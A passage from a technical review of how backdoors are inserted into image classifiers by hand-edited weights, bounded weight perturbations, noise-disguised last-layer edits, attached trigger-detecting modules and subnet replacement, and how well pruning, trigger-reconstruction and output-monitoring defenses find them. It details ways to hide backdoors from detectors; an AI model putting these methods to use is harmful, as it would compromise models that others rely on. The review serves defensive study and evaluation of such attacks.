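The CIFAR-10 results can't isolate the effect of the insertion method, because the trigger may also have affected the comparison with poisoning. Hong and colleagues optimize the trigger patterns in their meet-in-the-middle attacks, and they made the baselines by adding a trigger to 5% to 20% of the training images. They don't say whether the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks were given the original pattern or the optimized one. If it was the original, the hand-edited and poisoned networks differ in both trigger and insertion method. If it was the optimized one, the poisoned networks learned from a pattern designed to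 excite filters that a clean network already has. Training might then have reused filters that ordinary images also need, which would help the backdoor survive pruning.

### What this means for dormant neurons

Only the poisoned networks test the dormant-neuron claim, and they give it little support. If the backdoor sat entirely in dormant filters, pruning those filters should have removed it. Pruning lowered the attack success rate by only two to five percentage points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it lowered the rate by 18 and 27 points, so dormant filters may have carried part of the backdoor there, but most of it remained. Veldanda and Garg had already found that poisoned backdoors survived fine-pruning in most of their networks.

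The handcrafted networks aren't evidence of where training puts a backdoor, because the handcrafting method deliberately excluded filters with low activity on clean images. They do show that a backdoor doesn't need dormant filters. A dormant neuron, which has low activity on clean images, is easy to confuse with a spare one, which can be removed without making the network classify any worse. The SVHN attack used filters that were spare but active.

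The same attack does the opposite in the fully connected layers, where the attackers shifted the bias so that the chosen neurons are almost inactive on clean images. They did this to protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, in which a defender trains the network further on clean data. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity that passes through it, and the usual type of neuron also blocks corrections to its incoming weights while it is inactive. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the weights of a neuron that clean images never activate.

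Hong and colleagues fine-tuned each network for five passes through the clean test images, with these results for the convolutional networks:

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, checkerboard | 97% | 98% |
| SVHN, random pattern | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, square | 90% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, checkerboard | 82% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, random pattern | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 96% | 92% |

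The handcrafted backdoors did four to six points better with three of the CIFAR-10 triggers and four points worse with the watermark, so the advantage from silent neurons is modest. The SVHN path still reflects the expected defenses, since it runs through active filters in the convolutional layers, where pruning was expected, and through silent neurons in later layers, where fine-tuning was expected. The pruning test did not cover the fully connected layers, where removing quiet neurons could have removed part of the path itself.

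### Signs that poisoning and editing reach different solutions

Hong and colleagues also compared the curvature of the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. They measured it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla^2_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trig}}(\theta)\big)$$

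where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trig}}$ is the loss on triggered images labelled with the target class. Networks tend to have high curvature on the data they were trained to fit. A poisoned network has trained on triggered images and a handcrafted one hasn't, so the poisoned network should have the higher value.

Average curvature was usually lower in the handcrafted networks than in the poisoned ones. With a checkerboard trigger, it was 0.75 for the handcrafted network and 2.9 for the poisoned one on MNIST, and 10.6 and 33.0 on SVHN. With a square trigger on SVHN, the handcrafted network had the higher average, 17.9 against 15.3, but its standard deviation was 50. Fine-tuning also reversed the order for the MNIST checkerboard, leaving the handcrafted network at 2.5 and the poisoned one at 1.5. All the measurements come from small, fully connected networks. They suggest that the two methods reach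 different weights for the same behaviour, but curvature can't be used to identify which neurons contain the backdoor.

Handcrafted backdoors were also harder to activate with patterns the attacker never chose. Hong and colleagues altered test images until a network misclassified them, cut out the small patch that had formed where the trigger would normally go, and pasted it onto other images. In fully connected networks, these patches worked as triggers 44% to 97% of the time when the backdoor was inserted by poisoning, but only 13% to 19% of the time when it was handcrafted, not far above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

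A poisoned network seems to learn a looser rule than the attacker intended, while a hand-edited one follows the rule as written. The gap was smaller in convolutional networks. On SVHN, the patches worked about 45% of the time for poisoned networks and just over 20% for hand-edited ones, and on CIFAR-10 there was almost no difference. A looser rule could well occupy more neurons, but no one counted the neurons.

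### A small change to every weight

Hong and colleagues changed a few weights a lot. Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, tried the reverse, allowing every weight to change but none by much. If $\theta^0$ are the weights of the clean network, the new weights must satisfy

$$\max_i |\theta_i - \theta^0_i| \le \varepsilon$$

They found such weights by training on data that included a triggered copy of every training image. The loss trained the network to give the target class on triggered images and to match the clean network's predictions on all others. After each step, they moved any weight that was more than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value back to that limit. The method is poisoned training under a constraint, not a hand edit. The optimizer determines how each weight changes, but the attacker's limit rules out a backdoor that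 relies on a few greatly altered weights.

Tiny changes can be enough because they add up. If the weights into a neuron change by $\delta_i$ and its inputs are $x_i$, the neuron's total input changes by

$$\sum_i \delta_i x_i \le \varepsilon \sum_i |x_i|$$

With a thousand inputs of size 1 and a limit of 0.005, the total can shift by as much as 5.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two residual networks with 20 and 56 layers, which had clean accuracies of 91.5% and 93.3% respectively before the attack. "Largest change" is the biggest change to any weight as a percentage of the biggest weight, and "total change" is the sum of all changes as a percentage of the summed size of all weights.

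| Network and limit | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers, 0.002 | 86.8% | 18.1% | 0.09% | 2.5% |
| 20 layers, 0.005 | 87.3% | 90.6% | 0.23% | 6.0% |
| 20 layers, no limit | 90.2% | 99.98% | 2.19% | 10.9% |
| 56 layers, 0.002 | 89.3% | 75.4% | 0.09% | 4.2% |
| 56 layers, 0.005 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 0.22% | 7.5% |
| 56 layers, no limit | 92.9% | 99.99% | 3.09% | 15.5% |

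In the 20-layer network, the limit of 0.005 cut the largest change to about a tenth of its unrestricted value but the total change only to about half. The ratio of the average change to the largest was therefore about five times higher than without the limit, and in the 56-layer network about seven times higher. The limit spread the changes more evenly over the network, and the backdoor still worked.

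The 20-layer network lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy with the limit, which spread the changes evenly, and 1.3 points without it. This fits the idea that ordinary training concentrates some of its changes because this makes it easier to fit both kinds of image, though a tight limit makes any kind of training harder. The backdoor also worked under a smaller limit in deeper networks, perhaps because they have more weights to share the change.

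Garg and colleagues showed how the weight changes were spread, but they didn't ablate anything, so they didn't establish which neurons the backdoor depends on. Many small changes could still act through a few neurons that implement the whole backdoor. Hong and colleagues argue that backdoors made of small changes are fragile because random noise added to the weights can remove them. Their own handcrafted backdoors stayed at least 98% effective under noise strong enough to reduce accuracy by 5%, but they didn't run that test on networks made by Garg and colleagues' method.

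### A signal hidden in noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack that aims for a mathematical guarantee that its weight edits are disguised. It alters only the fully connected layers at the end of a trained image classifier and leaves the encoder, which is everything before them, unchanged.

Each neuron in a fully connected layer has its own column of incoming weights, $w^{(j)}$. In the altered columns, the attack replaces it with

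$$\tilde{w}^{(j)} = w^{(j)} + \eta^{(j)} + \xi^{(j)} s$$

The vector $s$ is a secret unit vector that all altered columns in the layer share. The random number $\xi^{(j)}$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and sets how strongly neuron $j$ responds to the direction $s$. The term $\eta^{(j)}$ adds random noise with variance $\tau^2$ to every weight in the column.

The encoder's output for an ordinary image has almost no component along $s$, so the last term hardly affects it. The attacker optimizes the trigger so that the unchanged encoder's output has a large component $\beta$ along $s$, which shifts neuron $j$ by about $\xi^{(j)}\beta$. In the last layer, the target class gets the largest $\xi^{(j)}$, so its score rises the most.

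The direction $s$ is sparse, with only $k$ of its $d$ entries non-zero. In ResNet-18, $k$ is 22 and $d$ is 512. But in all their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues rotate the coordinates so that $s$ follows the directions in which the encoder reacts most, and $s$ is sparse only in the rotated coordinates. In the actual weights, the attack changes nearly every entry of an altered column.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Choudhary and colleagues' attack changes every weight of the last layer, about 0.05% of the network, and leaves the rest alone. The attack success rate was 93.5% on average. The clean network put only 1.8% of images with the same trigger into the target class, so the last layer has a sufficiency score of about 0.92. Zhuang and colleagues found that this layer was never sufficient by itself when ResNet-18 learned a fixed trigger from poisoned data. The results differ because a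 network that learns a fixed trigger must build a detector for it in earlier layers, whereas Choudhary and colleagues computed a trigger that the existing encoder already passes on.

The attack reduced clean accuracy on ResNet-18 from 86.8% to 78.3%. On a vision transformer, it reduced clean accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.3% and had a success rate of 99.6%. The attack was much less reliable on traffic signs, where average success rates were 61% to 75% and results varied widely between runs.

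### What the proof assumes

The guarantee compares the backdoored network with a reference network that has the noise but not the signal, so its columns are $w^{(j)} + \eta^{(j)}$. Subtract the original weights, divide by $\tau$, and the columns of the reference network become random samples with no preferred direction. The columns of the backdoored network become samples that vary more along $s$:

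$$\mathcal{N}(0, I) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathcal{N}(0,\, I + \theta\, s s^\top), \qquad \theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$$

Telling these two cases apart when $s$ is sparse and unknown is a standard statistics problem called sparse PCA detection. The proof shows how to solve it with any backdoor detector. It multiplies samples from an unknown case by $\tau$, adds them to the weights of a clean network, and runs the detector on the result, which is distributed exactly like the reference network in one case and like the backdoored network in the other. For several layers, the proof swaps them one at a time and adds up the detector's small advantages.

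The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves sparse PCA detection when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt{d}$ and $\theta$ is small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$, where $t$ is the number of altered columns. This assumption is widely believed but unproven. The guarantee also applies in the limit of ever wider layers, and gives no figure for any particular width.

The reference network must also count as clean. This requires the original network to classify nearly all inputs by a clear margin and the noise to be too weak to change those classifications. Choudhary and colleagues checked this in nine combinations of architecture and dataset, and the original and reference networks agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of predictions.

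The backdoor is "undetectable" only relative to a network with harmless noise added to its last layer. Someone with a copy of the original network can immediately see that the last layer has changed, but by the theorem they can't efficiently tell whether the change is harmless noise or noise containing a backdoor.

The tested networks also appear to lie far from the regime that the theorem describes. For ResNet-18, Choudhary and colleagues report that $\theta$ was 419 to 1,164 times $k$, while the theorem's expression $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ is about 0.8 times $k$ for ten altered columns of 512 weights. They argue that the ratio of $\theta$ to $k$ doesn't grow with the width of the layer and so is compatible with a condition about the limit of large width, but that leaves the networks they built without a guarantee.

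On those figures, the noise doesn't even hide the signal from someone who has the original weights. In each column, the average squared length of the signal is $\sigma^2$ and that of the noise is $\tau^2 d$, so their ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2 d} = \frac{\theta}{d} \ge \frac{419 \times 22}{512} \approx 18$$

If a defender subtracted the original weights from those of the reference network, the ten columns of differences would have nearly equal lengths. For the backdoored network, the lengths would vary greatly with $\xi^{(j)}$. The defender could therefore tell the two networks apart by comparing these lengths, without finding $s$.

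Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors, all of which try to reconstruct a trigger. On average, the share of backdoored networks that a detector flagged differed by 0.12 from the share of reference networks it flagged, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One detector, FeatureRE, flagged every network or none in most settings, so it would have been uninformative about any attack. The tests show that these tools struggle with this backdoor, but they provide little evidence about how well a direct comparison of weights would work.

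### Similar behaviour, different footprints

The three kinds of edit can be compared on CIFAR-10, using residual networks of similar design. The handcrafted example uses a watermark trigger.

| Edit | Weights changed | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Chosen connections in the fully connected part | 92%, 92% | 100% |
| Garg and colleagues, limit 0.005 | Potentially every weight, each by a small amount | 91.5%, 87.3% | 90.6% |
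| Choudhary and colleagues | The whole last layer, with noise over the signal | 86.8%, 78.3% | 93.5% |

Direct editing can therefore change a small part of a network, change a large part, or make changes designed to look like noise. In each case, the network usually classifies normally but gives the attackers' intended output when the trigger is present. The type of change depends on the constraint each group of attackers imposed.

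## Small trigger-detecting networks placed inside or beside a classifier

In Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors, the classifier's ordinary training still influenced where the backdoor's path ran. Two other attacks remove that influence by having the attacker train a tiny trigger-detecting network without using the classifier's weights. The attacker then attaches this network to the classifier (the host) or overwrites a small part of the host with it.

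### A module beside an unchanged classifier

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a module called TrojanNet to finished classifiers without changing any of the classifiers' weights. The module is a fully connected network of 32 neurons, in four layers of eight, and has about 0.01% as many parameters as VGG-16. It receives only one 4×4 patch of the image, at a position the attacker fixes in advance. A trigger is a pattern in that patch with five pixels at 0 and eleven at 1, so there are

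$$\binom{16}{5} = 4{,}368$$

possible triggers, and each can have its own target class. Tang and colleagues trained the module to recognize these patterns and to output all zeros for anything else, including random pieces of photographs. On ordinary patches from five datasets, it stayed silent at least 99.85% of the time.

They describe any backdoored classifier with the equation

$$y(x) = h(x)\,g(x) + \big(1-h(x)\big)\,f(x)$$

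where $f$ is the normal classifier, $g$ is the attacker's chosen output, and $h$ is a switch that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. A poisoned network has to learn all three functions in the same weights. TrojanNet keeps $h$ and $g$ in the module and leaves $f$ alone. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs, with more weight on the module. When the module outputs zeros, the sum leaves the host's ranking of the classes as it was.

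The attack succeeded 100% of the time on traffic signs, two face datasets and ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. It also worked for every class at once, including all 1,000 in ImageNet. Poisoning worked much less well with several targets. On traffic signs, the success rate of a BadNets attack fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight. This could mean that learned backdoors compete for the same neurons. However, Tang and colleagues used poisoned data equal to 20% of the training set for each target class, so with eight targets there were more poisoned images than clean ones, which could explain the fall without any competition.

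This backdoor leaves every weight in the original classifier unchanged. Deleting the module restores the original classifier exactly, and adding it to a clean classifier transfers the whole backdoor. However, the module changes the network's structure, which is why Gu and colleagues had set a similar design aside.

Tang and colleagues also sketch a way to find backdoor neurons. For each neuron, a defender searches for the smallest input pattern that activates it strongly, since a backdoor neuron should need only a small one. For a neuron in their module, the search produced a pattern at the trigger's position, as expected, because the module receives only the pixels there.

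### A path inside the classifier

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, keep the host's structure and overwrite some of its weights, an attack they call subnet replacement. The detector has the same sequence of layers as the host, but is usually only one channel wide. They train it alone, to give an output near zero on clean images and a large value $a$, such as 20, on triggered ones:

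$$\min_{\tilde w}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tilde F(x;\tilde w)^2 + \lambda\big(\tilde F(x';\tilde w) - a\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the detector, $\tilde w$ its weights, $x'$ the image with the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The attacker then chooses one channel in each layer of the host and makes three changes:

1. The weights that connect the chosen channels to each other take the detector's values.
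2. The weights that connect the chosen channels to the rest of the host, in either direction, become zero.
3. In the last layer, the path's output connects to the target class and to no other class.

The path adds a large number to the target class's score when the image contains the trigger, and almost nothing otherwise. Because the path uses nothing from the host network, the attacker can train it once and write it into any network with the same architecture.

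Qi and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and inserted a path into each.

| Host | Median attack success rate | Median accuracy lost (points) | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.02, 0.74 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 | 0.05, 1.04 |
| ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 | 1.36, 65.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 | 5.85, 19.30 |

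The attack success rate was above 99% in all forty networks, so the choice of host mattered only for clean accuracy. Although the medians don't show it, three of the ten ResNet-110 networks lost more than 20 points of clean accuracy, and one fell from 93.33% to 27.88%.

*Subnet Replacement*, an earlier paper by Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), used a slightly wider path in VGG-16, with two channels in six of the thirteen convolutional layers. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time on average and reduced accuracy by 0.31 points. One channel throughout later proved to be enough, at least for a patch trigger.

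### Nine working weights and 9,198 zeros

Qi and colleagues report that the path takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity. That figure excludes the weights that the attacker sets to zero around the path.

Take one of VGG-16's widest layers, which connects 512 channels to 512 channels with 3×3 filters. Its weights number

$$512 \times 512 \times 9 = 2{,}359{,}296$$

A one-channel path uses a single filter, with 9 weights. To isolate the path, the attacker has to cut its output channel off from the 511 other input channels, and its input channel off from the 511 other output channels:

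$$2 \times 511 \times 9 = 9{,}198$$

The insertion therefore changes 9,207 weights, about 0.39% of the layer, but only 9 of them (1 in 1,023) detect the trigger.

Counting all thirteen convolutional layers in the same way, and assuming the path reads all three colour channels, gives 135 working weights and 70,632 zeros. Together they make up 0.48% of the 14.7 million convolutional weights, about ten times the 0.05% upper limit Qi and colleagues give for the path.

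A defender who compared the weights with the originals would find that most of the changed ones had been set to zero. The zeros on incoming connections keep the host's activity from disturbing the detector, and those on outgoing connections keep the detector from disturbing the host. Nearly all of the changed weights therefore keep the backdoor separate from the host and do not recognize the trigger.

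The path's channels are also unusually easy to test for necessity, because the path has only one per layer. Switching off any one of them stops information about the image from reaching the path's output, so ablating channels one at a time would identify all of them. Qi and colleagues did not run this ablation, but the result follows from the path's structure.

### Why the width of the host matters

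The same count explains much of the difference between architectures. If a layer connects $n$ channels to $n$ channels, a one-channel path changes this share of its weights:

$$\mathrm{Footprint}_l = \frac{2n-1}{n^2} \approx \frac{2}{n}$$

The share is 0.39% with 512 channels, 3.1% with 64, and 12.1% with 16. VGG-16's narrowest convolutional layers have 64 channels, while the standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 starts with 16. Skip connections in residual networks also cause a problem because they carry each channel past a block of layers unchanged. The path has to occupy the same channel through the block and around it, so the host loses that channel throughout a long run of layers.

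Qi and colleagues give two reasons for the loss of accuracy. First, the host loses the channels that the path replaces, which harms compact networks such as MobileNet-V2 more than wide ones. Second, the detector can react to some clean images, which the host then puts in the target class. A one-channel detector has little capacity, and with harder triggers its outputs for clean and triggered images overlap.

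This second problem says something about the triggers themselves. Qi and colleagues tested several on an ImageNet VGG-16 with 73.4% accuracy:

- A faint cartoon image or random noise over the whole picture worked over 99% of the time, at a cost of about one point of accuracy.
- A patch that varied in size, angle and brightness needed a two-channel path, succeeded 85.8% of the time, and reduced accuracy to 67.2%.
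- A photo filter needed three channels and still worked poorly. Settings that gave 92.4% success reduced accuracy to 63.0%, and settings that kept accuracy at 70.2% gave only 18.0% success.

The shortcut explanation for learned backdoors predicts this order. The photo filter can be compared with the layer-swapping experiments of Zhuang and colleagues, where a filter trigger had fewer critical layers than any fixed pattern. Although the two teams used different filters and networks, a backdoor may well need few layers but many channels.

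### Defences that look inside and defences that watch the output

Fine-pruning, which removes channels with low activation, gave opposite results on two backdoored VGG-16 networks in an appendix experiment. Qi and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer with a pruning ratio of 95% and an allowed accuracy loss of 20%, then retrained for 20 epochs.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
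|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 93.11% | 73.70% | 100% | 0% |
| Subnet replacement | 92.40% | 70.46% | 97.75% | 99.03% |

They attribute the difference to how the detector was trained. Training required only its final output to stay near zero on clean images, so its channel in the last convolutional layer could still be active on them. If pruning reached the full 95%, only about 26 of that layer's 512 channels remained, so the detector's channel must have been among the most active. Hong and colleagues' handcrafted path on house numbers also ran through active filters, but the attackers chose those filters deliberately.

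The result for the poisoned network is harder to generalize, because most of Veldanda and Garg's poisoned backdoors survived fine-pruning. The appendix also covers only one pair of networks, and both lost about 20 points of accuracy, which a real defender would hardly accept.

Neural Cleanse is a detector that searches for the smallest pattern that pushes images into each class. In the poisoned network, it recovered a pattern that matched the real trigger, with a total size below 5. In the subnet-replacement network, the pattern had a size above 40 and resembled a bird, the target class. Tang and colleagues found a similar result on traffic signs. Neural Cleanse and a second detector, NeuronInspect, both flagged networks with two kinds of trained backdoor, but gave TrojanNet scores close to those of a clean network.

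Both teams explain this by gradients, the slopes that such a search follows. For the target class,

$$\nabla_x F_{\text{backdoored}}(x) \approx \nabla_x \tilde F(x) + \nabla_x F(x)$$

where $F$ is the original network's score for that class. On clean images the detector is silent and its slope is tiny, so the search follows the host's slope and ends up drawing a bird. A poisoned backdoor is silent on clean images too, which makes this explanation incomplete. Hong and colleagues' finding that poisoned networks often react to patterns the attacker never chose may supply the missing part, since a looser rule would give the search a slope to follow from further away.

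STRIP checks a network's predictions rather than its weights. It blends each incoming image with other images and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, because a trigger tends to override the rest of the image. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 89.25% of the triggered images sent to the subnet-replacement network and 81.70% of those sent to the poisoned one. The two backdoors behave similarly under a defence that monitors outputs, though Qi and colleagues report that STRIP did much worse with other types of trigger.

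### Any place will do

For the larger datasets, Qi and colleagues inserted the path at ten random places in one trained network of each architecture. They used three ImageNet classifiers and a face recognizer for ten people.

| Host | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, worst and best place | Success rate, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 73.4% | 69.3%, 72.8% | 99.90%, 99.94% |
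| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.4% | 59.0%, 75.1% | 100%, 100% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.9% | 39.0%, 64.1% | 99.81%, 99.96% |
| VGG-Face | 98.9% | 98.5%, 99.2% | 99.78%, 100% |

The backdoor worked equally well wherever the path was placed, so finding the path in one of these networks would show only where it was randomly put, not where a network learns to detect triggers. The success rate on the clean ImageNet networks was below 0.1%, so every placement had a sufficiency score above 0.99. A path can therefore score almost perfectly on a causal test even when its location is arbitrary.

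The variation in clean accuracy reflects how the host network learned to classify images rather than the backdoor itself. In ResNet-101, the worst placement lowered clean accuracy by 18 points and the best by about 2, so some channels matter far more than others for ordinary images.

Training determined only how the detector works inside its narrow path. The result shows that a chain of single channels is enough to recognize a patch, which supports part of the shortcut explanation. But the attacker set the path's width, and a detector trained in isolation can't use the host's features or share its channels, while a network that learns the same trigger from poisoned data can do both.

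Poisoned networks do seem to share channels. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured how much the loss rises when they remove a single filter $k$, once for clean images and once for triggered images with the target label:

$$\mathrm{CLC}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f_{-k}) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f), \qquad \mathrm{BLC}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trig}}(f_{-k}) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trig}}(f)$$

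In ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including BadNets, Blend and WaNet, some filters had positive values on both measures. Removing them damaged both ordinary classification and the backdoor, so Li and colleagues call them hybrid filters. Tang and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which silencing backdoor neurons badly harmed normal performance. An inserted path has no hybrid filters, because the zeroed weights around it remove every connection through which it could contribute to ordinary classification.

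*BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for locating backdoor neurons by testing them on models with inserted backdoors, where the correct neurons are known. Some of these models were made by subnet replacement. A method that finds the isolated path in such a model may still fail on a backdoor that shares its filters with the main task.

### The other TrojanNet

A second method with the name TrojanNet works in almost the opposite way. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, hide a complete second network in the weights of the first. A secret key determines a permutation $\pi$, which shuffles the weights within each layer. In their original order, the weights $w$ classify traffic signs, say, and in the shuffled order $w_\pi$ they recognize people. Training adjusts the same numbers for both tasks at once:

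$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{public}}(w) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{secret}}(w_\pi)$$

The network performs the second task only after someone with the key rearranges the weights, so no image can activate that task and the method is not a backdoor in the sense of BadNets. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls the method a different strategy because the public and secret tasks belong to unrelated applications. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists both TrojanNets and describes Tang and colleagues' version as retraining the model, although that version leaves the host's weights unchanged.

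Adding the hidden task reduces accuracy very little. A ResNet-50 trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 94.45% accuracy, compared with 94.33% for one that also held a CIFAR-100 classifier. With ten keys, each for a separate classifier of the same images, average accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100.

The hidden task can't meaningfully be assigned to particular neurons here, because every weight the key shuffles serves both networks. The weights of one neuron in the public network are scattered over many neurons in the secret one. Ablating a public neuron would therefore remove a few weights spread across the secret network, in a pattern that a researcher without the key could not recognize.

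Guo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has a permutation that performs well on a given task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In their experiments, however, they found good permutations quickly when they had a network already trained on the secret task to match against. When they rearranged the weights of a CIFAR-100 classifier with no hidden task to resemble those of a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reached 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for a network trained to hide that task. Finding such a permutation therefore doesn't show that someone put it there.

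## Poisoned training confined to neurons chosen in advance

Subnet replacement puts a backdoor in a known place but isolates it from the host network, while ordinary poisoned training leaves it uncertain which neurons carry the backdoor. BDefects4NN, a collection of backdoored image classifiers by Xiao and colleagues, takes an intermediate approach. For most of its models, they picked a set of neurons in every layer in advance and let poisoned training change the weights of only those neurons and the output layer.

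Xiao and colleagues confined the poisoned training to chosen neurons so that they could test localizers, the methods that search for backdoor neurons. They assume that a few neurons are mainly responsible for any backdoor, and cite earlier attacks and defences in support. But they also argue that the TrojAI models, in which training could change every weight, would not work as a test set, because networks have so much spare capacity that all the neurons might pick up the trigger pattern. There would be less need to confine the training if ordinary poisoning reliably put the backdoor in a few neurons.

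### Choosing where to plant the backdoor

Xiao and colleagues started from a clean classifier and scored how much each neuron contributes to its output on clean images of the target class:

$$c_i = \big|F(x) - F(x;\, a_i \leftarrow 0)\big| \approx \left|a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. The first expression is the effect of ablating the neuron, and the second approximates that effect without ablating every neuron in turn. They ranked the neurons in each layer by this score and divided the ranking into blocks. The top 5% of every layer formed one candidate location, the next 5% another, and so on. They used four block sizes: one or two neurons per layer (20 candidates), 5% of each layer (20), 10% (10) and 20% (5). This gives 55 candidates per network, ranging from the neurons that matter most for ordinary images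 to those that matter least.

Xiao and colleagues then used four attacks to insert a backdoor into each candidate location. Three of them, BadNets, Blend and TrojanNN, poison the training data. TrojanNN adjusts its trigger until it strongly activates particular neurons. For these three attacks, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned only the chosen neurons and the output layer on poisoned data. The fourth attack is the subnet replacement of Qi and colleagues.

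With four architectures (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), this makes 880 candidates for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. Xiao and colleagues kept 1,654 of the 2,640. The kept models had an average attack success rate of 99.28%, and their clean accuracy was 7.23 percentage points below that of clean networks. Compared with poisoning the whole network, confining the training lowered attack success by 0.59 points and clean accuracy by 1.92 points. Among the kept models, a backdoor restricted to an arbitrary block of neurons therefore worked about as well as one that could form anywhere.

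Larger blocks did more damage. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of VGG-13 was 91.5% with one or two planted neurons per layer and 62.7% with 20%. Subnet replacement was the worst case, leaving ResNet-18 with about 40% accuracy at the largest size. If the detector takes a share $p$ of the neurons in every layer, the attack changes this share of a typical layer's weights:

$$\mathrm{Footprint}_l = p^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

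At $p = 0.2$, the detector's own weights make up 4% of the layer, and the zeros that isolate it make up another 32%.

### How well localizers find the planted neurons

Because the planted neurons are known, a localizer's guess can get a score. Xiao and colleagues use a weighted Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets and gives more credit for the neurons that matter most. Let $P$ be the planted neurons, $G$ the localizer's guess, and $r_i$ the share of planted neuron $i$ in the response to triggered images, so that the shares add up to 1. Then

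$$\mathrm{Overlap} = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup G|} \sum_{i \in P \cap G} r_i$$

Suppose there are ten planted neurons and a localizer selects ten, five of them correctly. The two sets together contain 15 neurons. If the five correct ones account for half of the response, the overlap is $10/15 \times 0.5$, or 33%. If they account for 90% of it, the overlap is 60%.

They tested six localizers on CIFAR-10. Four are backdoor defences: fine-pruning, channel-Lipschitz pruning, Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning. Neural Cleanse is used here to pick out the neurons that react to the trigger it reconstructs, and adversarial neuron pruning looks for neurons sensitive to weight perturbations. The other two come from software engineering. Deepmufl alters parts of the network and tests the results, and SLICER picks the neurons that contribute least to predictions on clean images.

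The table gives the overlap for each planted size, averaged over the four architectures. The last row gives the expected overlap from picking a share $p$ of every layer at random, which is about $p/(2-p)$.

| Localizer | One or two neurons | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
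| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| Random guess | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

The average over all six is 17.64%. It would probably be lower in practice, because Xiao and colleagues gave the localizers the number of planted neurons in each layer, which a defender wouldn't know. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse search only the layer before the output, so they miss every planted neuron elsewhere. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether planted neurons have low activation on clean images.

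Xiao and colleagues note that deepmufl and SLICER improve as the planted set grows. Most of deepmufl's improvement comes from random guessing also scoring higher on larger sets, and deepmufl barely beats random guessing at any size from 5% upwards. SLICER clearly beats random guessing, but the ratio of its score to the random score falls from more than four at 5% to one and a half at 20%.

Channel-Lipschitz pruning shows the opposite pattern, and its decline is more relevant to where backdoors sit. At the 20% size, the method selects as many neurons as were planted, so an overlap of 18.8% means that the planted neurons it found accounted for less than 38% of the response to the trigger. The neurons that produced most of that response no longer had the largest Lipschitz bounds. A backdoor confined to one neuron per layer probably needs unusually large weights in that neuron, whereas one that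 can use a fifth of the layer can divide the effect among many neurons. The abnormal channels that Zheng and colleagues found in ordinary poisoned networks may therefore reflect how few neurons the backdoor uses, rather than something every backdoor needs.

The effect was even stronger in a supplementary test on VGG-13 with DFST, the photo-filter attack. Channel-Lipschitz pruning scored 77.3% with one or two planted neurons per layer, but 3.4%, close to random guessing, when 5% of each layer's neurons were planted.

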